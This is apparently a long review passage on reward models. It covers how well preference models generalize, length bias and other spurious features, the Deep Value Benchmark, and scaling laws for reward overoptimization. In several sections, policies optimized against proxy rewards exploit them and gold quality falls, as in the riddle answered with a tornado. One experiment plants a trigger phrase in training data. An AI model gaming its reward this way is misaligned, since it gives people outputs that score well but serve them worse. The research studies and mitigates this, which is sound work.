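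Binz and colleagues did not respond to Live Science's questions about this criticism (*Can AI really simulate human thinking?*). Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that four tasks don't refute the general approach but do shift the burden of proof.

A broader test by Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, weakens the shortcut explanation. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and tested eight of them on 27 experiments with parts of the text removed. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over random guessing. When they also replaced the details of what participants saw with placeholders such as "some points", the models did worse than guessing, so the models clearly relied on the content of the tasks. The result doesn't show how much the earlier choices alone could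 predict, since a model trained only on choice sequences might use them better than one that suddenly loses the rest of its input.

Earlier choices do help predict choices between gambles. On data from Peterson and colleagues, Centaur exceeded the estimated noise ceiling, which was possible only because the estimate ignored the order and context of choices. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict each choice independently, it reached about half the ceiling and did no better than a specialized model. The earlier choices could reflect a person's tastes, or just a habit such as alternating between buttons.

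Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Cross-Centaur* that tastes are part of the explanation. They had 591 people each complete several tasks, and trained a model to predict each person's choices in one task from their choices in another. The improvement in prediction was small, but it depended on using the right person's data, so a habit tied to one task can't explain all of it. For tasks about risk and delay, with evidence from a different type of task, the model typically assigned the actual choice a probability of 48.7%, compared with 47.9% for the best untrained language model.

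Training models on many experiments also improved their predictions less for new experiments than for familiar ones. All 14 of Oh and Gobet's models predicted familiar experiments better than the best language model without this training, but only three did so on 18 new experiments. Larger models were clearly better on the new experiments but hardly better on the familiar ones, which suggests that transfer depends heavily on what a model learned about human behavior in pretraining. Later training can reduce that knowledge. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that turning a base model into an assistant consistently makes it worse at predicting people's responses in experiments.

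Other critics object to treating Centaur's predictive success as a theory of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behavior without modeling cognition and would fit almost any data with statistical regularities. Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, add that it behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. For example, its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. The implausible behavior is the more serious problem for reward models, which have to predict people's choices in unusual conditions but don't have to explain them.

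### What questionnaires reveal about values

Questionnaires seem to offer a more direct count of human values. In *Universals in the Content and Structure of Values*, Shalom Schwartz (1992) asked people in 20 countries how important various values were as guiding principles in their lives. The ratings formed ten groups, including benevolence, security and achievement, which Schwartz arranged in a circle. People who rate one value highly tend to rate its neighbors highly too, and to give less weight to values on the opposite side. Two axes summarize the circle: one contrasts openness to change with conservation, and the other contrasts self-interest with concern for others.

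Jonathan Haidt and colleagues' moral foundations theory originally proposed five foundations of moral judgment: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In *Mapping the Moral Domain* (2011), Graham, Nosek and colleagues found that five factors fit people's answers to a moral questionnaire better than fewer factors did.

The exact number of categories depends partly on researchers' choices. Schwartz regards the circle as a continuum, and a 2012 revision divided it into 19 values instead of ten. A 2023 revision of the moral questionnaire split fairness into equality and proportionality, giving six foundations.

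More importantly, these methods count the ways people differ, not the things they care about. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that explain why people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with another. If everyone condemned torture equally strongly, their answers about torture would not vary, and no factor would reflect this value.

The factors also leave out much of the detail in each answer. If answers to a question have a correlation of 0.6 with its factor, the factor explains 36% of the variation in those answers. The other 64% is a mixture of noise and opinions specific to that question.

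Judging a particular case takes still more information. Two people who value loyalty equally may disagree about whether a nurse who reports a colleague's mistake owed loyalty to the colleague or to the patients, and we couldn't predict that disagreement from their loyalty scores. Similarly, knowing that people have a general concern for care and fairness wouldn't let us predict that they treat a jaywalking child more leniently when no adult is present.

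### Dimensions of similarity

Similarity judgments can better test how many dimensions particular cases require. In *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements*, Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020) showed people three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. They collected 1.46 million answers about 1,854 objects, covering at most 0.14% of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets.

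Their model describes each object by a list of non-negative numbers, most of them close to zero. The similarity $s_{ij}$ of two objects is the sum of the products of their numbers, and the chance that people pick object $k$ as the odd one out is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s_{ik}} + e^{s_{jk}}}$$

Suppose a tablet and a vent both score 1.5 on being man-made, a fox scores zero, and the objects share nothing else. The similarity is then 2.25 for the tablet and the vent and zero for the other two pairs, so the model predicts that 83% of people will pick the fox.

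The model used 49 dimensions, most of which had a clear meaning such as being edible or colorful, and predicted 64.6% of new answers. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the estimated noise ceiling was 67.2%, so the model captured about 92% of the possible improvement over guessing. The number of dimensions isn't fixed, since a later analysis of 4.7 million answers found 66. The answers were also judgments of similarity, not preference. These dimensions may provide the concepts that people use to judge things, but they don't determine which things people like.

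### How much do interactions add?

The three sets of results are easier to compare as shares of the best available accuracy, after subtracting what random guessing would achieve.

| Task | Model | Share of the benchmark's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles | Expected utility | 90% |
| Gambles | Mixture of theories | 98% |
| Moral dilemmas | Sum of the characters' utilities | 82% |
| Moral dilemmas | The same, with two penalties | 96% |
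| Moral dilemmas | Formula after four rounds of changes | 100% |
| Similarity | 49 dimensions | 92% |

Only the similarity task is compared with a noise ceiling. The other two are compared with the best network, which may itself have missed some structure. The final moral formula reaches 88% of the 80.4% limit, which is overly optimistic. The gamble figures are also for the majority's choice on each problem, which is easier to predict than one person's.

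In both choice tasks, adding up separate contributions accounts for most of the accuracy, and interactions account for much of the rest. The interactions are built from simpler parts. People have to distinguish children from adults and legal from illegal crossing before the combination can affect their judgment. This resembles the staircase functions described earlier, which gradient descent learns one step at a time. The theorem that every efficiently computable function has small parts guarantees some compositional structure. These experiments are evidence for a stronger kind, because researchers could name many of the parts and a network learned to combine them from choices alone.

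Structure was easier to find in these experiments than it would be for a reward model, because each gamble came as a short list of payoffs and probabilities, and each dilemma as a list of characters and traffic signals. The networks did not have to infer from a description whether someone was a criminal or a crossing was legal. The designs also left out most of what might matter in a real accident, such as whether the driver could have braked earlier, so no analysis of these choices could have found rules about those factors.

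## Do reward models carry over to new material, and do they learn the right features?

Unlike the networks in those experiments, a reward model has to score free text, often on subjects its training comparisons never covered. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 15 million pairs of forum answers and tested how far their scoring carried over to quite different material.

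### Fifteen million forum comparisons

The pairs came from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where readers vote answers up or down. Wang and colleagues took two answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. They trained Qwen2.5 language models of three sizes for one pass through the data, then measured the usual Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets from other sources.

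| Kind of test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting flawed answers (3 sets) | loss falls | loss falls | loss falls |
| Objectively correct answers (6 sets) | no improvement on any set | falls slightly on two sets, rises on some harder ones | falls on all six |
| Subjective preferences (3 sets) | no downward trend | no downward trend | no downward trend |

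Some of the flawed answers contained planted factual errors, and others were well written but incomplete or off topic. Loss on these tests followed a power law, so each doubling of the data reduced it by about the same proportion. The objective tests paired right and wrong answers to questions in areas such as mathematics, programming and science. Only the largest model improved on all of them, which suggests that a network needs considerable knowledge before it can use votes to learn which answers are correct.

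The training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues think the model had learned a more general representation of preferences. The drop resembles the sudden improvements in the staircase simulation described earlier, but a single drop in one training run is weak evidence for their interpretation.

A smaller experiment compared sources of training data using the 7-billion-parameter model. One version was trained only on data from StackExchange's mathematics board. The table gives accuracy on four benchmarks. The first consists of votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena.

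| Training data | Chatbot Arena votes | Objective questions | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| StackExchange, all boards | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% | 60.7% |

Votes on mathematical answers predicted preferences between chatbots as well as votes on all subjects combined. Wang and colleagues conclude that general preferences transfer across domains. Some of the transfer could come from a shared preference for longer answers, especially on the Arena votes, where 63% accuracy is not far above guessing. Length is a less likely explanation for the other benchmarks because they include many polished but wrong answers.

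Reward models may not even need explicit comparisons. *WildReward* (2026) trained them on the feedback in ordinary users' conversations with chatbots instead of annotated pairs, and they did about as well on standard benchmarks as conventional reward models.

### Why did the subjective tests show no trend?

The three subjective test sets were Arena votes, comparisons by trained annotators (HelpSteer2) and labels from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspect that their models and the test labels differ on style. The models' preference for long, formatted responses weakened during training, while some of the tests favor such responses. To correct for this, they predicted each test label from a weighted sum of the model's reward difference and the differences in length, lists, headings and bold type.

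The larger the models and datasets, the more the correction changed the results on the Arena votes and GPT-4's labels. With the correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one, except on GPT-4's labels, but more training data still brought no improvement. The correction barely changed the results on HelpSteer2, so style can't explain the flat curve there.

Noisy labels are another possible explanation. Noise raises the loss of every model, but it doesn't normally hide an improvement unless the models are already close to the best possible accuracy. It can even make the loss rise as a model becomes more confident. For example, a model that agrees with 70% of the labels and always predicts a reward difference of 0.85 has an average loss of 0.61, which rises to 0.95 if the difference grows to 3 and the rankings stay the same. However, the correction for style should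 remove most of this effect because it also rescales the rewards to fit the labels, and the curve stayed flat after the correction.

The forum votes may also lack details that matter to the people in the tests. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence for this by also training 72-billion-parameter models on other preference datasets and testing them on Arena votes with the correction for style.

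| Further training | Starting from the ordinary language model | Starting from the forum-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 comparisons (HelpSteer2) | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| 800,000 comparisons (RLHFlow) | 68.1% | 68.9% |

Adding fifteen million forum votes to the small dataset gained 1.9 percentage points, and adding them to the large one gained 0.8. Replacing the small dataset with the large one, without any forum votes, gained 3.4 points. The two datasets differ in content as well as size, but more closely related comparisons seem to provide something that the votes don't.

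A creative writing benchmark more clearly separates noise in the labels from structure that the models missed. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which removes differences in objective quality. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), its pairs are matched for length, and 11 professional evaluators scored the texts for creativity, style and emotional resonance after eight hours of training. Standard reward models chose the preferred text only 52.7% of the time, while generative reward models that reasoned before judging reached 81.8%. The higher score means the labels can't have been mostly noise, so the standard models must have missed real regularities.

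Larger standard models did not close this gap, since those with 27 billion parameters did worse than those with 7 billion. Individual models' accuracy ranged from 18% to 92% across genres. A score far below 50% suggests that a model has learned a rule that favors the less preferred text in that genre. The flat curves in *WorldPM* are therefore poor evidence that subjective preferences lack structure, and better evidence that one community's votes don't determine another's tastes.

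### Newer tests of larger and reasoning models

A generative reward model writes its verdict as text instead of producing a number from a linear layer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that standard reward models were more accurate at 7 or 8 billion parameters but gained little from growing to 70 billion, while generative ones improved more with size. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of short stories with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At every size, judges that reasoned first agreed more often with a reference model than judges that answered immediately. Training raised one 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's agreement with the reference model from 60.0% to 83.2%. The reference model itself agreed with Reddit votes only 79% of the time, so these figures don't measure agreement with people.

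Some judge models seem to need little training data if they have explicit criteria. In *CDRRM* (2026), one model writes criteria for each comparison and another applies them. The second model improved up to about 3,000 training examples and then stayed level up to 20,000. This fits the idea that pretraining supplies most of the necessary concepts, although a plateau doesn't show that the remaining errors are noise.

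Tests with more varied preferences are harder. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses four responses to each request that differ in qualities such as formality, length and technical detail. Language models then wrote a new prompt to suit each response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt requests a precise legal definition and another an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models ranked 70% of pairs correctly, and the best at choosing among all four responses was right 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The model with the highest pairwise score had 8 billion parameters, while the largest tested had 685 billion.

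*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also found little relation between size and accuracy on individual users' preferences. The 20-billion-parameter version of the InternLM2 reward model was less accurate than the 7-billion version in all three domains. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate frontier model tested, didn't exceed 76% accuracy in any domain.

High benchmark accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will be useful. RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 cases, most with one good response and three worse ones (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for successful RLHF. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges were more accurate than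 the direct judges but produced worse policies in seven of eight matched comparisons.

### Why a comparison doesn't reveal its reason

One explanation for such mismatches is that a reward model can predict the right choice from the wrong feature. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to fetch a box large enough for some toys. In every training comparison, the person prefers a large red box to a small blue one. A model that scores size and a model that scores redness both fit the data perfectly, but they rank a large blue box and a small red one in opposite orders. More comparisons of the same kind can't distinguish the two models, as in the earlier example of confident and accurate answers.

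The two features don't have to coincide perfectly for this to happen. Suppose labelers always choose the more accurate answer, and a network correctly identifies that answer in 70% of pairs. Suppose also that the more accurate answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs, whether or not the network identifies it correctly. When the two clues conflict, length is more often right, so the best predictor always chooses the longer answer and is right 80% of the time. On new material where the more accurate answer is longer in only 20% of pairs, this predictor is right 20% of the time, while a model that ignored length would still be right 70% of the time.

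*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical result showing that reliance on such spurious features can persist even with unlimited data from the same distribution. But if the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the network can measure the real reasons for them exactly, enough data will eliminate the spurious feature's influence, provided that the feature sometimes varies independently of those reasons. A better network can also help, because it measures the real reasons better. If the network in the example could recognize accuracy in 95% of pairs, it would do best to follow accuracy whenever the clues conflicted.

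Wang and colleagues' results on length fit this account. Their models' choices were more strongly correlated with length than the forum votes were. Early in training, the models were right on 82% of pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which people preferred the shorter one. As training continued, the first figure stayed about the same while the second rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of data. The models generally depended less on length and formatting as they and their datasets grew. Formatting influenced both the models and the voters less than length did.

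The direction of a length bias depends on the training data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer solutions to mathematics problems. A fixed bonus for brevity would have made this bias worse.

### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025, NeurIPS) applies the logic of the red box to human values. In each trial, a language model reads about a user's earlier choices between AI assistants. For example, the user might always prefer a formal assistant that avoids harm to an informal one that promotes justice. The model then predicts whether the user would choose a formal assistant that promotes justice or an informal one that avoids harm. If it predicts the second, it has generalized from the value instead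 of the style.

The benchmark uses 11 values, such as honoring commitments, security and tradition, and 20 pairs of superficial preferences. Crowdworkers confirmed that the values seemed deeper than the superficial preferences. In a separate check, people identified which option had which value and style 98% of the time.

Across about 105,000 predictions, the nine models followed the value only 30% of the time, and every model was significantly below 50%. The table shows how often each model followed the value with the standard prompt, when asked to reason first, and when explicitly told to generalize from the value.

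| Model | Standard | Reasoning first | Told to use the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |

Larger models did not do reliably better. In three of five comparisons within model families, the smaller model followed the value more often, and the average absolute difference was 7 percentage points. Models picked up some values more easily than others, with tradition at 51% and universalism at 42%. Increasing the number of earlier choices from 5 to 40 made almost no difference, which is expected because every example supports both explanations equally.

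For the same reason, following the style isn't a logical mistake. A person who saw a user choose formal assistants 40 times might also expect the user to choose a formal one again. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that people who were told the user's values predicted choices correctly 91% of the time, but this doesn't show what people would infer from the ambiguous examples alone.

The results with explicit instructions are more worrying. The instructions removed the ambiguity about which kind of feature to use, yet the models followed the value only 33% of the time on average. Accuracy was high when Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models which values were involved, so the models could evidently apply a named value but struggled to infer it from a pattern of choices. Their written reasoning often mentioned the superficial features, which may be why reasoning before answering made the results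 worse.

The benchmark is indirect evidence about reward models, because the language models learned from examples in a prompt rather than from training on comparisons. A value and a style also rarely coincide perfectly in real data. The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

### Right choices for unsound reasons

Generative reward models provide another kind of evidence because they generate reasons for their choices. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "spurious correctness" for a correct verdict with an unsound justification. In its example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. A judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but the reason it gives is that the sympathetic reply has a bulleted list.

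To measure how common this is, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each human preference and decide whether a judge's explanation contained the same key reasons. Two judges with nearly equal accuracy differed greatly in how often their explanations contained those reasons.

| Judge | Correct on HelpSteer3 | Share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons | Correct with sound reasons |
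|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |

When Lai and colleagues used each judge to train a policy, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving and the policy trained with RRM-32B became much worse, although rewards rose for both. Two judges are too few to establish that unsound reasons caused the decline.

Training only on verdicts can make a model's reasons worse. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. When Lai and colleagues instead rewarded the model only if both its verdict and its explanation were right, that share fell to 29.2% and accuracy rose to 76.3%.

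These rates depend on what Gemini 3 Pro identified as the real reason. Its own rate of 5.6% is the lowest of all the judges, probably in part because its explanations were compared with its own assessment. A model's written explanation also may not describe what determined its verdict. But a standard reward model provides no explanation, so developers can't make even this imperfect check.

### Factoring, reasons and ties

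Yang and colleagues try to remove spurious features without identifying them in advance. Their method, CausalRM, converts the embedding into two vectors and calculates the reward from only the first. A second output layer learns to predict preferences from the other vector, while training changes that vector to make the prediction fail. A decoder learns to reconstruct the embedding from both vectors, so that together they keep its information.

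CausalRM was right on 62.3% of pairs from dialogue datasets unlike the training data, compared with 59.7% for a standard reward model. On unfamiliar mathematics problems, the figures were 85.6% and 83.0%. The advantage was larger when Yang and colleagues planted a spurious feature. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in training, then to 30% of both in the test. On familiar kinds of dialogue, this lowered the standard model's accuracy by 11.4 points to 59.2%, and CausalRM's by 1.7 points to 70.6%.

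It isn't clear why the method works so well. The planted phrase helps predict the training labels, so the objective favors encoding it in the first vector, which determines the reward. Limiting how much information that vector can carry may help, but another method with a similar limit lost 4.0 points. In general, no method can separate causes from correlates using only comparisons in which they always occur together.

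Stated reasons supply the missing information directly. In Hwang and colleagues' method, a person compares two recordings of a robot and adds a sentence such as "the cube is larger." A language model turns the sentence into a vector $\psi$. The method then takes the part of each recording's embedding $\phi$ that lies along this vector:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi$$

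Training makes this part of the embedding account for the preference. In the stricter version of the method, the rest of the embedding must contribute equally to both recordings' rewards.

Hwang and colleagues tested this in simulations where the larger of two cubes always had the same color during training on a given task, and then swapped the colors. On the task of picking up the larger cube, a reward model trained on comparisons without reasons was right 60% of the time after the swap, and one trained with reasons was right 82% of the time. When the models had to work from images, the figures were 17% and 71%, so the model trained without reasons had clearly learned to follow color. When the models did not have to work from images, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy only slightly without reasons, but from 82% to 91% with them. Providing reasons for only a quarter of the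 comparisons was enough to reach 78% accuracy.

The reasons in these simulations were computer-generated and always correct, whereas people may give incomplete reasons or may not know why they prefer something. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had three people judge the resulting behavior without knowing which method had produced it. Adding reasons to the preference training raised the share of favorable judgments from 33% to 65% in one setting and from 23% to 67% in another. But preference training with a regularization term did about as well as the full method, so reasons may not be the only way to get such gains.

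Ties teach the reward model to ignore spurious features. To make a tie, Moya and colleagues take a preferred response, change only its spurious features, and pair it with the original. Each version counts as the winner half the time, so training pushes their rewards together. If the two rewards differ by $m$, the push is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$. For the same change in features, a difference of 2 therefore produces a push about eight times as strong as a difference of 0.2. For this reason, Moya and colleagues select the ties on which the model's rewards differ most.

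They tested this with DPO, using the implicit reward of a small Llama model. In one task, features such as a hotel's age were positively correlated with its quality in training but negatively in the test. The model chose the better hotel 92.1% of the time with 500 selected ties, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties. In another task, the safer of two answers usually had more emojis in training but fewer in the test. The model chose the safer answer 68.4% of the time with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. The method depends on being able to change the spurious features without changing anything that matters. This is easy with emojis but much harder with a confident tone, which may be justified in one answer and misleading in another.

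### When the network learns a different simple rule

A reward model can learn the wrong rule even when preferences have a simple structure, because "prefer the longer answer" is as simple as "prefer the more accurate answer" and much easier to compute from text. Evidence that a few features explain most choices therefore doesn't show that a reward model will score answers on the features people care about.

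A reward model that has learned a wrong rule also makes systematic errors. If it has learned to reward length, it makes the same mistake whenever length and quality diverge, whereas random errors would partly cancel over many prompts. Several reward models trained on the same comparisons may all share this mistake.

The most useful additional data are comparisons on which the competing rules disagree. Suppose that people choose the larger box 90% of the time and that the only possible explanations are size and color. Five comparisons between a large blue box and a small red one would then identify the right explanation with about 99% probability. But someone has to suspect color before choosing those pairs. Text has a great many possible substitutes for the right feature, and an optimized policy may exploit one that nobody thought to test.

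## How does quality change as a policy is optimized harder against a learned reward?

A little optimization against a reward model usually improves a policy, but a lot can make it worse. To find where quality starts to fall, researchers need to know the true quality of the policy's responses at every stage, which would take a huge number of human judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of people. Several later studies copy this design.

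### Proxy and gold rewards

The gold reward came from a 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold reward as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the proxy and gold rewards.

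One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 draws, the answer with the highest proxy reward was "A sponge". Out of 100 draws, it was a description of a tornado. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

Single prompts are erratic, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve. Gao and colleagues measured optimization pressure by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting policy's gold reward to zero. The gold reward then fits

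$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for best-of-N and reinforcement learning respectively. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly further optimization erodes it. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) Both coefficients depend on the proxy and on the method.

With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, a best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, reaches zero. The KL divergence there is $d^2 = 4$, which corresponds to about 148 draws, and the gold reward is $\alpha^2/4\beta = 1$.

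| Draws | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

This curve is flat near its peak. Sixteen draws achieve 90% of the possible gain, and overshooting to 1,000 draws loses only 5%. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

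The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Because $\beta$ is in the exponent, a modest improvement in the proxy can move the peak a long way. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20. The formula can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives that Gao and colleagues tried extrapolated less well.

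Reinforcement learning increased KL divergence from the initial policy much more than best-of-N did for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. A random change to a policy's wording increases the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward, while a small, targeted change can affect both. Gao and colleagues found that the methods' gold rewards were more similar when compared at equal proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

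Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At any given divergence, the gold reward was about the same with or without the penalty. Lambert, however, writes that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on the training settings, so the question is open.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

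Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed and $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew, so the gold reward peaked later and higher with larger proxies. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

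With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Averaged over sizes, the loss was 0.686 after training on 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after training on 8,000. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons gave 0.684, so the proxies needed new comparisons and not just more training. The earlier estimate of a few hundred comparisons assumed ideal conditions, and these GPT-3 models learned almost nothing from several times that number.

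Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxy reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of model size or amount of training data. Their results weakly supported this. If this held generally, developers could predict overoptimization from an ordinary accuracy test, but later studies with other kinds of reward suggest it doesn't.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

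In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same hump-shaped curve with DPO, even though DPO has no fixed proxy for the policy to exploit. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of KL constraint. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 judged a model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

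As the divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Under loose constraints, most models did best after training on only a quarter of the comparisons. No comparison had been repeated by then, so repetition can't explain the decline. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest declined little or not at all when trained with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic function of the KL divergence, but a quadratic function of $d$ did about as well as the formula. The rise and later fall in win rate is therefore better established than the exact formula. Divergence alone doesn't determine quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) tested a modified version of DPO, and the setting with the highest win rate, about 92%, also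 moved the policy furthest.

Rafailov and colleagues also checked whether models with more accurate implicit rewards were better policies. Among models of the same size, accuracy had no discernible relation to win rate.

### How much can a given number of comparisons achieve?

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a simple rule for how the largest gain any policy can achieve depends on the amount of data.

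Suppose every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. Developers compare $M$ pairs of responses, chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The gain $\Delta$ is the average gold reward of the policy's response minus $\mu$.

The $M$ pairs contain at most $2M$ different responses, of which at most $2pM$ on average are candidates for the prompt. The comparisons reveal nothing about any other response, so its expected reward remains $\mu$. The policy therefore can't do better than picking the best of about $2pM$ normal draws. Let $Z$ be the amount by which the best of these draws exceeds $\mu$, or zero if none does. For any positive number $t$,

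$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]} \le \mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}] \le 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second replaces the largest of the draws' exponentials by the sum of all of them, each of which averages $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$, and adds 1 for the case where $Z$ is zero. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

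The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

The KL divergence sets a second limit. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards, so the average of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ over its responses is at most $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. If another policy is within a divergence of $K$ from it, a standard inequality from information theory gives

$$t\Delta \le K + \log \mathbb{E}_0[e^{t(R-\mu)}] \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

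where $\mathbb{E}_0$ is the average under the starting policy. Dividing by $t$ gives the earlier expression with $K$ in place of $\log(1+2pM)$, so the gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Since both limits apply,

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

With $p = 0.1$ and 10,000 comparisons, about 2,000 of the compared responses are candidates and the data limit is $3.9\sigma$. (The best of 2,000 normal draws is actually about $3.4\sigma$ above the mean.) A hundred times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to $4.9\sigma$. If the policy's divergence is capped at 2, the gain can't exceed $2\sigma$, however much data there is. With 10,000 comparisons, increasing the divergence beyond 7.6 doesn't raise the limit any further.

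Aouad and colleagues also describe a method whose gain, for large amounts of data, is within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of this bound. Developers choose about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair to get a full ranking. The policy then draws up to $e^K$ candidates from this set and returns the highest-ranked one. The factor of $\sqrt{2}$ also holds for noisy labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, though it may take more comparisons.

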